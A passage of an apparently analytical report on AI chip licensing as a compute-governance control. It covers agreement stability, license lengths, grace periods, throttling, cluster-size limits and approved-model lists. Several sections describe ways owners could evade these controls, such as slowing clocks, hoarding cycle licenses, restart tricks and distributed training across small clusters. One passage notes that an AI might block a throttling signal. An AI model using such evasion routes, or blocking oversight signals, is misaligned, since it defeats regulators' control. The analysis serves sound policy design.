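Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. The state that cheats first can therefore expect W × (1 − d) × p, and its rival can expect W × (1 − d) × (1 − p). Neither has a reason to cheat as long as

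W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

Dividing both sides by W × (1 − d) gives the highest chance of winning at which the agreement still holds:

| Value of winning (W) | Risk of catastrophe (d) | Agreement holds if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

The report's main text summarizes the result as three conditions for a stable agreement: states value winning at least 1.5 times as much as cooperating, the risk of catastrophe is at least 10%, and the first cheater's chance of winning is at most 75%. The first condition should be *at most* 1.5 times, as in the appendix, because a bigger prize makes cheating more tempting. The other two inequalities are in the right direction, but 75% is slightly too high. With W at 1.5, d at 10% and p at 75%, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.0125 times as much as cooperating. The agreement would hold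 if the risk of catastrophe were just over 11%.

The appendix also wrongly states that cooperation is stable, whatever the cheater's chance of winning, if d > 1/W. The correct condition is d > 1 − 1/W. If winning is worth three times as much as cooperating (W = 3), d must exceed 67%, not the 33% that the printed formula gives.

The result depends heavily on how much states want to win. Aarne and Petrie suggest that very fast detection would bring p close to 50%. Even then, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, the agreement fails if W is above about 2.2. They estimate that W would be between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to the amount. They set W at 1.5 because they assume states care much more about keeping what they have than about gaining more. They base the 10% risk partly on a survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median estimate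 was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes the agreement look more stable than it would be, as the authors acknowledge, since most states would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed. The model can't be used to tell whether reporting or locking is better, because nobody has estimated p for either. It also assumes that a cheat has already succeeded, so it leaves out the main attraction of locked chips, which is that many attempts to cheat might fail.

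### When the response comes too late

Responding immediately to a violation does little good if the damage is already done. Aarne and Petrie accept that an agreement based only on verification would be unstable and dangerous if a brief violation could cause a catastrophe or give one side a decisive advantage. In April 2025 they thought either outcome unlikely, because nearly instant verification would leave a cheater perhaps a few hours to act.

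That estimate applies only to chips that send attestations. A secret data center full of "lost" chips would send none, so rivals would learn of a violation there only when they found the building or saw its results, which might take months.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models how much time a country has to respond if another cheats on an agreement to pause AI development. The model has two countries, one of them six months behind the other. If the follower cheats at the start, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating after two years needs only 5.74 months. As the time to respond shrinks, monitoring has to improve, and eventually it costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring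 extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

The model also shows that monitoring good enough to deter cheating can still give little protection if deterrence fails. In the main example, which uses illustrative numbers, a 32% chance of catching the violation in time is enough to deter a calculating government. A government that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time.

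Gan also questions whether a threatened state would respond at all. Aarne and Petrie assume it would, so in their model a more dangerous race makes the agreement more stable. In Gan's model, the state can choose. If a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, a leader that catches its rival cheating would rather stay paused than race, and a rival that knows this has no reason to fear being caught. No amount of monitoring can then support the agreement until about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Chips that stop without a renewal could restrain the cheater during those months even if no government was willing to respond, provided the cheater hadn't found a way around the check.

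## How long a license should last

A chip that stops without a renewal still works normally until its current license runs out, whether the approvers have refused to renew it or have gone offline. The validity period, which is the length of time or amount of work one license covers, therefore affects both how long an outage the chip can run through and how long its owner can keep computing after being refused a renewal. If a license has 20 days left, the chip can run through a 20-day outage, but an owner who has just been cut off can also use it for those 20 days.

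### Leases on files

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) is an early account of expiring permissions. It describes workstations that keep local copies of files from a central server. Local copies save time, but a workstation might go on reading an old copy after someone else has changed the file. The server therefore gives each workstation a lease, which guarantees that the file won't change for, say, ten seconds without the workstation's approval. During that time, the workstation can read its copy without checking with the server. When someone wants to change the file, the server asks the leaseholders for approval. If one has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits until that lease expires and then makes the change.

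Approvers of AI chips want to be able to tell, from elapsed time alone, that a machine they can't reach no longer has permission to run.

A shorter lease reduces the wait for an unreachable workstation but requires more messages. Using measurements from V, an operating system built at Stanford, Gray and Cheriton calculated that a ten-second lease would cut checking traffic to a tenth of what it would be if workstations checked on every read. The server's total load would then be within 5% of its load with an unlimited lease, so longer leases would reduce it very little.

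Lengthening a license has diminishing returns. Moving from daily to weekly licenses would save an operator 313 renewals a year, but moving from weekly to monthly would save only 40 more. If software handles the renewals, even the first saving may matter little. Avoiding renewal work is therefore a weak reason to issue licenses that last for months, except at sites where someone has to carry in each new license by hand.

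A file server can also set a different lease term for each file and workstation, giving distant machines longer leases and granting none for files that change constantly. Approvers could similarly give a hospital longer licenses than a large training cluster. Petrie and colleagues propose licenses for particular actions, and these could be short because a lapse would not interrupt the chip's other work. A ruleset that expires on the same date for every chip does not allow these differences.

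The comparison has limits. A workstation whose lease has expired requests another and usually loses a fraction of a second, whereas a fail-closed chip stays idle until its approvers return. Gray and Cheriton also assume that machines follow the protocol and have reasonably accurate clocks. They warn that a workstation with a slow clock may keep using a lease after it has expired by the server's clock. This fault is rare in a file system, but a chip's owner might try to cause it.

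### Days, a month or three months

The published proposals for AI chips suggest licenses that last from a few days to three months. Two of the figures below come from Petrie's 2025 off-switch design and two from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

| What expires | Suggested period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| License for the main type of security block | Days | Leaves time to restore communication after a network failure |
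| License for the block that uses no cryptography | A month | Each license reveals part of a shared secret |
| First flexHEG rulesets | A month | Lets approvers fix bugs in new firmware quickly |
| Later flexHEG rulesets | Three months | Keeps owners on the current rules once the firmware is stable |

Only the first of these reasons is about outages. The block without cryptography needs monthly licenses because each license reveals 50 of its 10,000 secret bits. Petrie allows for about 100 licenses in five years, 40 more than a strict monthly schedule needs, which leaves some for restarts. Those licenses would reveal at most half the secret, and an attacker who could make one guess a second would still need about a year to forge a license. Five years of daily licenses would reveal all but about one of the 10,000 bits.

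A chip with both types of block would need valid licenses for both, since each type controls circuits that the chip can't run without. In an outage, it would therefore stop when the shorter licenses ran out, even if the monthly ones were still valid.

The flexHEG periods apply to firmware, so they determine how long an owner can keep using old rules. Approvers could shorten them again if AI began changing so fast that the rules needed frequent revision. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes another way to force updates, in which each license specifies the oldest firmware version it will work with. With three-month licenses, an owner could then ignore an update for up to three months, until the current license ran out.

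All these figures are illustrations, and none comes from data on how often approvers fail or how long they take to recover. Nobody runs such a scheme, so there are no direct records.

### Renewing before expiry

How early an operator renews matters as much as how long the license lasts. Suppose each license is valid for T days and the operator renews it every r days. The chip has T days left just after a renewal and T − r days left just before the next one. If an outage starts at a random moment, the time left on the license is equally likely to be any value between T − r and T days.

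An outage of less than T − r days never causes a lapse, and one of more than T days always does. For an outage of D days that falls between those limits, the chance of a lapse is

(D − (T − r)) / r.

If an operator renews a 30-day license only when it expires, there is no spare time (T − r = 0), and a three-day outage has a 3/30, or 10%, chance of causing a lapse. An operator who renews the same license weekly always has at least 23 days left, so a three-day outage does not cause a lapse.

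If approvers refuse to renew a license, the chip responds exactly as it does to an outage, so the same calculation applies. If they decide at a random moment to cut an owner off, the chip stops between T − r and T days later.

| License | Chance of lapse in a 3-day outage | In a 14-day outage | In a 25-day outage | Delay before a refusal takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, renewed at expiry | 10% | 47% | 83% | 0 to 30 days |
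| 30 days, renewed weekly | None | None | 29% | 23 to 30 days |
| 7 days, renewed at expiry | 43% | 100% | 100% | 0 to 7 days |
| 7 days, renewed daily | None | 100% | 100% | 6 to 7 days |

Renewing licenses early makes enforcement slower on average. With a 30-day license, renewing weekly instead of at expiry raises the average delay from 15 days to 26.5, though the longest delay is still 30.

Renewing early also allows much shorter licenses. A seven-day license renewed daily is safer in a three-day outage than a 30-day license renewed at expiry, and it stops a refused owner within a week. To be sure of surviving an outage of D days, a license must be valid for at least D + r days, where r is the number of days between renewals. If renewals are frequent, that is barely longer than the outage. However, under any schedule, stopping a refused owner takes at least as long as the longest outage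 that chips are sure to survive. Dalrymple suggests that policies might change every ten minutes. If chips enforced those changes by expiry alone, an outage of more than ten minutes would stop them.

If a data center renews its 30-day licenses only at expiry, and they all expire together, a three-day outage has a 10% chance of stopping every chip. If the expiry dates are spread evenly over the month, the same outage is certain to stop a tenth of the chips by the time it ends. A hospital with spare machines would probably prefer to stagger its licenses, while a developer whose training run needs every chip at once would probably prefer them to expire together.

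The Friday data center already requests new licenses each Monday to replace those that expire at midnight on Friday, so it can always keep running for at least four days without its approvers. By Friday afternoon it has used nearly all of that margin.

Petrie's designs would need some care with early renewal. In the 2025 design, a block adds each new license to its remaining allowance. An operator who received a 30-day license every week would gain 23 extra days each time, so after the first license the approvers should issue weekly top-ups of seven days. In the 2024 firmware design, a chip starts using a new license only when the current one runs out or the chip restarts, so an operator who renews early has to store the new license until then.

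### Clocks and cycle counters

The table assumes that licenses expire after a set period, but a license can instead expire after a set number of clock cycles. Petrie's sample license of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles would last a fast chip, running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, about 6.8 days at full speed. If the chip is idle half the time and runs at a fifth of its normal speed while idle, the license lasts about 11.3 days. A chip whose clock pauses can keep its license indefinitely, so the regulator knows the earliest date on which the license could run out but not the latest.

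This flexibility could help in an outage. An operator with two days of full-speed cycles left could stop less important jobs, run the chips at a fifth of their full speed and keep essential software going for ten days. A license with a fixed end date and two days left would expire on that date, however little the operator used the chips.

An owner who expects a refusal can use the same flexibility. *Technical Options* warns that an operator might secretly leave chips unused to save up time on their licenses, and suggests requiring usage reports. Cycles are also a poor measure for when a ruleset should expire, because the least busy chips would keep the old rules longest, and an owner could prolong them on purpose by leaving chips idle.

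An owner could extend a license by slowing the real-time clock that measures it. A clock that loses 1% adds about seven hours to a 30-day license, and a stopped clock would make the license permanent while the chip worked at full speed. If the license is measured with a cycle counter, slowing the chip's own clock gains nothing because the work slows by the same amount, so the owner would have to interfere with the counter itself. Petrie would have chips compare several readings and cancel the rest of the current license if the readings disagreed. That would deter tampering, but a faulty sensor could stop an honest owner's chip early, and the owner could not get a replacement license during an outage.

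A license could have both a cycle limit and a final date, and expire at whichever came first. Owners then couldn't save unused cycles indefinitely, but the chip would again need a clock that its owner couldn't slow down.

### Licenses kept in storage

Spare licenses extend the time a chip can run without its approvers. A stock of s unused licenses, each lasting T days, can postpone a lapse, or the effect of a refusal, by up to sT days of full-speed use. Four of Petrie's sample licenses would add 27 days to the time left on the current one.

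A license measured in cycles doesn't expire in storage, so an owner could collect spares for months before doing something that approvers would want to stop. Petrie proposes that regulators issue more licenses only after receiving attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. If a regulator let each chip hold two spares and replaced every used license at once, a busy chip could always run for at least 13.6 days without its approvers. An owner refused new licenses could run the chip at full speed for up to 20.4 days.

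The cap on spares also matters to an approver that loses its records. Gray and Cheriton note that a server that loses its record of leases in a crash can wait for the longest term it ever grants, by which time they will all have expired. An approver could do the same with licenses that expire on a set date, but not with undated ones in storage, which might be used years later.

Memory on the chip sets another limit if each license uses up a fuse. Restarts use up fuses faster because each one starts a new license. Suppose a chip has 100 spare fuses and 18-day licenses, enough for about five years without interruption. If it restarted every 30 days, it would use one license in full and lose the last six days of a second. At two fuses every 30 days, the fuses would run out after about four years and one month. The chip could then no longer record which licenses it had used, so it would have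 to stop for good or risk accepting old ones again.

### What a power cut does

A restart erases the rest of the current license in both of Petrie's designs. Saving the remainder would require memory that the chip can rewrite but its owner can't. An owner who could rewrite the memory could copy it when the license was new and restore that copy whenever the license had nearly run out.

After a power cut, a chip with the 2024 firmware can load a spare license and keep running. Each cut uses up one spare, so a chip with four spares can survive four cuts while its approvers are unavailable, but the fifth stops it. Several small licenses are therefore safer than one large license for the same amount of work, because a single power cut would erase the large one.

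Chips with the main 2025 design can't store spare licenses, so they have to wait for the approver after every restart. Petrie's firmware paper suggests that chips without secure memory request approval at every start-up, which would give them the same weakness.

The table of lapses understates how many of these chips would stop during an outage. If machines restart about once every 30 days because of power faults, repairs or software updates, roughly a tenth of them would restart during a three-day approver outage and stay down, even if their licenses had weeks left. Operators could postpone updates but not faults. A blackout would stop the whole data center unless batteries or generators kept the chips on.

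Longer licenses don't protect against a restart, which erases the whole allowance whatever its size. The danger is greatest when one event, such as a storm or an attack on the electricity grid, both cuts power to the chips and makes the approvers unavailable. Petrie also proposes circuits that reset a block's allowance when they detect the sudden voltage changes that attackers use to skip security checks. An irregular power supply might trigger these circuits by mistake, and a chip could then lose its license without switching off.

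### Sites without an internet connection

At a data center kept off the internet, renewing a monthly license every week would take about four deliveries a month instead of one. *Technical Options* suggests a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. Licenses could come in through it as often as approvers liked, and no data could leave through it.

This would suit the firmware design, because an approver who has a list of the chips' identification numbers can sign licenses without hearing from the chips again. But if the approver also wants proof that the chips have used their old licenses, reports must leave the building. A regulator may then have to let the site send reports out, give up a strict limit on its spare licenses, or send inspectors to collect the reports.

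An inward diode alone won't work for the main 2025 design, because the chips must first send out random numbers. By Petrie's estimate of 10 kilobytes per chip, 10,000 chips would send out 100 megabytes at each renewal, or about three gigabytes a month if licenses are renewed daily instead of monthly. Guards could limit how much data leaves, but checking the contents would be hard because encrypted secrets also look like random numbers.

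### Signing months ahead in 2020

In 2020 the internet's Domain Name System faced a long absence of the people who renew its digital signatures. The system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and the signatures let computers check that the answers are genuine. These checks depend on a master key guarded by ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, trusted representatives from around the world normally gather four times a year to unlock the key and sign enough material for three months.

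The signatures expire, and computers that check them reject any answer that lacks a valid signature. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) warned that if nobody held the next ceremony, the checks would fail from July 2020 and domain names would stop resolving across the world. By then, the pandemic had prevented many of the representatives from traveling. Spreading them across several countries made it harder for them to conspire but also meant closed borders could keep them apart.

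On April 16, ICANN's board approved four options, in order of preference:

1. Hold the ceremony in Virginia on April 23 as planned, with at least three representatives present.
2. Hold it by May 8 with only the three representatives who lived in the United States, which left nobody to spare if one fell ill.
3. Hold it by June 19 near Los Angeles with local staff and no representatives in the room.
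4. Stop signing, and ask network operators everywhere to switch off the checks.

ICANN chose a version of the third option and kept the original date. Seven people met in a secure facility in El Segundo, California. The representatives took part remotely, after sending the items that unlock the key to staff near the facility. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020), the official record, lists signatures for three quarters instead of one, enough to last until the end of March 2021.

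ICANN kept the extra sets from the nine months of signatures and released each on the normal schedule to Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, the top level of the naming system. Pavez (2020), who managed the keys, announced the release of the last set on November 16. The team signed for three more quarters in February 2021, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 42* (2021), and again spread out the releases. Pavez (2021) reported in *SKR 2021-Q4 has been Transmitted to the RZ Maintainer* that the last of those sets went out in August, about when it would have after an ordinary ceremony.

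The individual signatures were also short-lived. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes nine ten-day slots per quarter, with signatures that overlap by at least five days. In the terms used above, r is ten days and T is at least 15, which leaves at least five days to fix a problem before the old signature expires.

Approvers of AI chips could copy this arrangement. At one meeting, they could sign six months of weekly licenses and leave them with a custodian, who would release one to each chip every week. The approvers could then be absent for months without stopping anyone's work, and the custodian could still cut off an owner within about a week by withholding the next license. If the owner held the licenses instead, a refusal might not take effect for six months.

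The custodian would need only the signed licenses, not the keys, so a thief could release the stored licenses but couldn't make more. Keeping copies at several sites would protect against an outage at one, though each copy would be another target. The approvers would also have to agree in advance on who could order the custodian to stop releasing licenses, since they might be out of reach when a danger appeared.

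ICANN had an easier task than chip approvers would. Everyone involved wanted the signatures renewed, and Verisign had no reason to seize them early. ICANN also saw the problem in February and had until July to solve it, because it schedules each ceremony well before the old signatures run out. An attack on the approvers of AI chips might come with no warning, so they would need to sign the spare licenses in advance.

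Approvers could sign licenses in advance this way under the firmware design, but not under the main 2025 design. The main design uses random numbers to prevent chip owners from hoarding licenses, which would also prevent approvers from signing licenses before an absence.

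## Grace periods and reduced operation after a license expires

Early renewal and stored licenses postpone a lapse, but the last license can still expire before the approvers return. A designer who wants to avoid both a full shutdown and unrestricted operation can let the chips run for a fixed time after expiry, slow them down, or limit them to certain kinds of work.

### When a grace period is only a longer license

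Suppose a license lasts 30 days and the chip then works normally for a seven-day grace period. The grace period is automatic and everyone knows about it in advance, so the operator can plan on 37 days, and so can an owner whom the approvers have refused. If the operator renews weekly, the chip will keep running through a 30-day outage, and a refusal will take effect 30 to 37 days after the decision. A 37-day license would give the same results, so this grace period only lengthens the license.

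The name could mislead officials into thinking the license lasts only 30 days. They might then promise other governments that an owner who is refused renewal will stop within 30 days, when stopping could take a week longer.

A grace period is useful only if the chip, or the people around it, behave differently once it begins. The mildest change is to include a warning in the chip's attestations that it is running on an expired license. This would help people who depend on the data center but don't run it, such as the hospital, which could start moving its software elsewhere. The operator would hardly need the warning, since its own software would have reported the first failed renewal, perhaps weeks earlier.

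A stronger safeguard would be for the chip to keep a signed record of the jobs it runs during the grace period, which the approvers could demand before issuing another license. This would discourage owners who expect to need another license from using the grace period for forbidden work. It would not discourage an owner whom the approvers had already refused for good, because that owner would have nothing to lose.

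The chip could also slow down during the grace period. Suppose it runs at full speed for two days after expiry and at 20% for the next ten. A refused owner gets the equivalent of four days' work from each chip, while a hospital gets 12 days of service, most of it reduced. A 12-day grace period at full speed would serve the hospital better, but it would give the refused owner three times as much computing.

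### What Nvidia's software does without a license

Nvidia already sells software that works this way. Its virtual GPU software lets several virtual machines (simulated computers) share one Nvidia chip. Each virtual machine normally borrows a license from a server at startup and returns it at shutdown.

Nvidia's current instructions for the version meant for AI and other computing describe two grace periods. A machine that has not obtained a license runs at full capability for 20 minutes. A machine that had a license and then lost contact with the license server has seven days by default, though customers who run their own license servers can change this period. When the grace period ends, performance falls, and a machine that never had a license drops to an idle level. Full capability returns as soon as the machine gets a license.

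The gap between 20 minutes and seven days makes commercial sense because a machine that held a license last week probably belongs to a paying customer with a broken connection. Approvers of AI chips couldn't rely on the same reasoning, since the owner they most want to stop may be one whose license has just expired.

Performance in Nvidia's graphics products falls in two steps, 20 minutes and 24 hours after a machine starts without a license, according to Nvidia's general licensing guide. The guide to release 16, an older version, gives the limits at each step.

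| Time since start-up without a license | Graphics | General computing |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | Full capability | Full capability |
| After 20 minutes | At most 15 frames per second | Slower |
| After 24 hours | At most 3 frames per second | Stops |

General computing here means programs that use CUDA, the software through which most AI programs run on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference* adds that an unlicensed machine gets a limited share of the chip's resources, which prevents some applications from running correctly. In the final stage, after a day, someone using a remote desktop would still see a picture, though a very jerky one, but an AI model would stop running entirely.

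Nvidia counts these times from when the virtual machine starts, so an owner could apparently get another 20 minutes by restarting it. If each restart took five minutes, the machine would run at full capability 80% of the time, and a program that saved its progress could continue through the interruptions. Few paying customers would bother, but an owner whose AI chip had been refused approval might. To prevent this, a licensed chip would have to record the start of its grace period in memory that the owner can't rewrite.

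The same problem would arise if designers added a grace period to Petrie's 2025 off-switch, whose allowance returns to zero whenever the power fails. Three days of operation after each restart would let an honest operator keep working after a blackout while the approvers were offline. To prevent owners from restarting the chip indefinitely to gain more time, the chip could blow a fuse for each grace period and allow only 20 in its lifetime. But an owner who had been refused approval could use all 20 in a row and run the chip for another 60 days.

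### How customers avoid a lapse, and why regulators can't copy them

Nvidia's customers can lose licenses by accident. If the clocks on a machine and its license server differ by more than ten minutes, the machine can't get a license. Nvidia uses this check to stop customers from setting their clocks back, but it often blocks computers that failed to adjust for daylight saving time. A support note from Nvidia (2025) describes test systems in which virtual machines often shut down abruptly without returning their licenses. The server holds each of those licenses for seven days, so there may be none left for working machines. Approvers who capped the number of active licenses could cause the same shortage, because a chip that burned out would count toward the cap until its license expired.

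Nvidia's license system has several protections against interruption. A customer can link up to nine license servers, so that another takes over if the main one fails. The customer can keep these servers in its own building, disconnected from Nvidia, and load them with a file of licenses valid for three years. A machine with no network connection can read its license from a file on its own disk. Each virtual machine also needs a token that tells it where to find the license server. According to Nvidia, these tokens lasted 30 days in the first version of the system and six months in the next, and now last 12 years.

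These protections suit a company that mainly wants customers to pay. If a regulator stored three years of licenses in an owner's building, it could be unable to refuse that owner permission to run its chips during that time. Backup servers are safer for a regulator to adopt, provided the approvers control them. But they help only with technical failures, because extra servers can't issue a license that the approvers haven't agreed to sign.

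For some Nvidia deployments, including some that run ordinary office programs directly on a whole chip, only the customer's contract requires a license, so these deployments in effect fail open. The chip's status report describes the chip as licensed even though no server has issued a license.

Nvidia can accept an occasional mistaken slowdown partly because it warns customers that it doesn't design its products for medical or life-support equipment, or for other uses where a failure could injure someone. A national licensing scheme would cover chips regardless of use, and a disclaimer from the regulator wouldn't protect a hospital that relied on them from a mistaken slowdown.

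Intel On Demand avoids much of this difficulty because its licenses cover only certain extra functions, and the rest of the processor works without a license. This is easy to arrange when the licensed functions run on separate circuits, but much harder for an AI chip, which uses largely the same circuits to run a hospital's model as to train a dangerous one.

### Slowing the chip

A chip could slow down instead of shutting off. A 2024 report from the research organization RAND, by Kulp and colleagues, describes chips that would drop to 1% of their normal performance when a license expired. One simple way to do this would be for the chip to work during only one of every 100 clock cycles.

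Ansari describes another RAND idea, reusing the counters that Nvidia's H100 already has for operations, memory traffic and power. Additional circuits would cap each count at a maximum set by the license. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to meter a chip but the weakest against a determined owner, because engineers designed the counters to find faults and firmware can access them.

The most detailed work on throttling is a Princeton paper, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data center chip, and restricted its memory in various ways while it ran language models. They designed these restrictions to restrain an AI that might be misbehaving, and didn't test them as a response to expired licenses, but a chip could also apply them when its license ran out. It would then need no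 outside signal. The Princeton design relies on one, which an AI or a hostile owner might try to block.

Ma and colleagues chose four controls. Three act on the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares. One reduces its size, one delays its responses, and one limits how often it can respond. The fourth control limits access to the small, fast memory inside each of the chip's cores.

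A language model works in two phases, and each control affects them differently. In the prefill phase, it processes the user's text all at once, which requires a lot of calculation. In the decode phase, it generates the answer piece by piece and spends much of its time waiting for data. The researchers cut each resource to an eighth of its normal level, or made the delay eight times as long.

| Control | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode |
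|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Slower L2 replies | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer L2 replies | 66% | 19% |
| Less access to core memory | 63% | 17% |

Any one of these controls would leave either prefill or decode at least four-fifths as fast as before, so a license lapse would probably have to trigger two of them together to slow both phases substantially. The study doesn't cover training, which probably resembles prefill more than decode because it also processes large batches of data.

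The controls would need little extra circuitry. The largest needs about 10,700 flip-flops, circuits that each hold one bit, on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Each control switches in a single clock cycle, and the slowest takes about 80,000 cycles to take full effect. That is about 57 microseconds at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles a second, although the paper gives it as roughly 50 milliseconds.

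But none of the four slows a chip to anything like 1% of normal speed. The deepest cuts leave about a fifth. Slowing the clock of the chip's internal network cut speed further in prefill, to 13%, but left 41% in decode. When Ma and colleagues paired restrictions that each halved performance, most pairs left more than the quarter of normal speed that would remain if their effects multiplied, because a program already waiting on one bottleneck loses little to another.

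The researchers rejected slower clocks because they wanted to restrain language models without disabling everything else. They tried the four memory controls on six other programs, including scientific simulations and graphics, and most slowed far less than language models did. After a license lapses, this selectivity might spare a hospital's scan-processing software, but it wouldn't spare a language model that the hospital used to summarize patients' records.

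### A hundred thousand slow chips

Throttling acts on each chip, but the danger regulators worry about usually comes from many chips working together. A company with 100,000 chips at 1% of normal speed has as much computing power as 1,000 chips at full speed. At 20%, the largest slowdown from a single Princeton control, it has the equivalent of 20,000. These are upper limits because large clusters always lose some time to coordination, but slower chips also produce results more slowly, which reduces the load on the network between them.

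Suppose each chip in such a fleet performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second at full speed, which is plausible for an H100 in a large training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A US executive order, in force from 2023 until January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

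| Speed after the lapse | Equivalent full-speed chips | Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 20% | 20,000 | 14 days | 145 days |
| 1% | 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |

At 20% speed, the company could finish the larger run in under five months. Throttling would delay the company, increase its electricity use, and perhaps let competitors catch up, but wouldn't stop it. At 1% speed, the larger run would be impractical, though the company could still pass the EU's threshold within a year. It could also use the chips to finish a run that was nearly done when the license expired. If 1% of the work remained, a run planned for 29 days would need another 29 days at 1% speed.

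The slowdown that restrains this company would leave the hospital with too little computing power. A program that normally answers in two seconds would take ten seconds at 20% of normal speed, which staff might tolerate, but three minutes and 20 seconds at 1%. At 1%, a hospital with 50 chips would have the computing power of half a chip. A uniform percentage leaves the most computing power to the owners with the most chips, who are also the most likely to attempt a dangerous training run.

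Approvers could write a milder slowdown into the hospital's licenses than into the developer's. This would work as long as they knew in advance what each owner would do with its chips and the hospital's chips stayed in the hospital. A smuggler would value the hospital's chips more than others because they would slow down less after a refusal.

### Small clusters at full speed

A baseline ruleset can limit the size of a job instead of its speed. After a lapse, a chip might work normally as long as it belonged to an isolated cluster of, say, 16 chips. The company's 100,000 chips would then become 6,250 separate clusters. Each could run at full speed, but on the same assumptions a single cluster would take about 50 years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The hospital might notice no change if its software needed only a few chips at a time.

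To enforce this rule, a chip has to identify the other chips it is working with. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections between AI chips, which could prove how a cluster is arranged and limit how many chips can join it. In a flexHEG, the second processor could do this. It would hold a short list of partner chips, exchange keys only with them, and encrypt all the fast traffic so that no other chip could read it. When the license lapsed, the processor would reject any list with more than 16 entries.

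The cluster must still send out its results, and an owner could exploit this by having each cluster train a copy of the same model, sending the changes out through ordinary computers, and combining them. The second processor would therefore have to limit how fast data leaves the cluster. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. At one megabyte a second, sending a full set of changes would take about 39 hours. The same connection could carry about a million characters of text a second, more than enough for the hospital.

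An owner could compress the changes. If compression made them 100 times smaller, each exchange would take about 23 minutes, and the clusters could do a lot of training between exchanges. Ansari lists methods for training across separate sites among the main threats to controls on computing. The limit on outgoing data therefore matters as much as the limit on cluster size, and researchers would have to test both against the best available methods.

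Passing all of a chip's traffic through a second processor might also slow the chip while its license is valid. Ansari notes that nobody has published how large this slowdown would be.

Even a perfect size limit would restrict training far more than it would restrict the use of finished models. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. If the company had already trained or stolen a dangerous model of that size, the baseline would let it run thousands of copies.

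### A list of approved models

The other baseline that Petrie and colleagues suggest, which allows only work that authorities have signed as safe, would address this problem. The check could use a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes completely if anyone alters the file. It might work as follows:

1. Before any lapse, authorities test a model together with the program that runs it and the filters that block harmful requests. They sign the hash of each part.
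2. After a lapse, the operator asks the chip to load the model.
3. The second processor computes the hashes of what the operator has supplied and compares them with the signed ones.
4. If they match, it lets the chip run the program but prevents any change to the model's parameters, so the operator can't train it further.
5. If they don't match, it refuses to load the model.

Such a list wouldn't need a size limit. A company could serve an approved model to millions of people on all 100,000 of its chips for as long as the approvers were unavailable.

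Requiring an exact match also makes software harder to update. If the hospital's supplier fixed a bug, the hash would change and the chip would not run the corrected version until authorities signed it. In a short outage this would hardly matter, since the hospital could keep using the old version. In a long one, operators would have to keep running software with known security flaws. They would also need to have submitted their software for approval beforehand. A small company with an unusual model might have to shut down because no authority had tested it yet.

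An owner could still misuse an approved model, for example by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The training would need other chips, but the approved model could supply unlimited training data.

A baseline could combine both rules, allowing any program to run on a cluster too small for serious training and approved models to run on clusters of any size. This would help the small company with the unusual model, but it would also bring back the danger of thousands of small clusters running an unapproved model.

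### Separating research from deployment

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Aarne and Petrie, proposes treating chips used for research differently from those used for deployment (running finished models for users). Deployment chips could keep working under the baseline ruleset, while research chips would need a license. A lapse would then interrupt the development of new models but not the services people already rely on. This distinction would also reduce the damage a single approver could do by vetoing licenses for research chips.

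At the Friday data center, the hospital's software would keep running after midnight and the training run would stop. Neither the hospital nor the regulator would need to know why the renewal hadn't come. This is much better than using a chip that has to treat both jobs the same way.

Keeping research off the deployment chips is difficult because much of the work in modern training consists of running a model. Developers have the model attempt a task many times, then adjust it to favor the attempts that succeeded. If the baseline limited only cluster size, a developer could run the attempts on deployment chips and use its licensed chips just for the adjustments. If the baseline instead allowed only approved models with fixed parameters, developers couldn't train or test new models on the deployment chips. They also couldn't keep running the attempts there, because the model changes after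 each round. Its hash would no longer match the approved one, so the second processor would block the next round.

Manufacturers could make separate chips for research and deployment. This would be simple to verify but wasteful, because many operators would like to train models at night on machines that serve customers during the day, and demand for the two kinds of work changes over a chip's life. Manufacturers could instead make every chip a deployment chip by default and let a license temporarily turn it into a research chip. Operators could then move chips between jobs, but anyone who found a way around the license check could turn any chip into a research chip.

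A lapse would also stop some work that regulators want. Safety researchers need to run untested models and change their parameters to learn how they behave, and authorities need to test a model before adding it to the approved list. If research licenses lapsed for several months, the list would not change, and researchers looking for faults in approved models would lose their best equipment. Approvers could reduce this harm by giving safety laboratories longer licenses.

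### A fallback that nobody can repair

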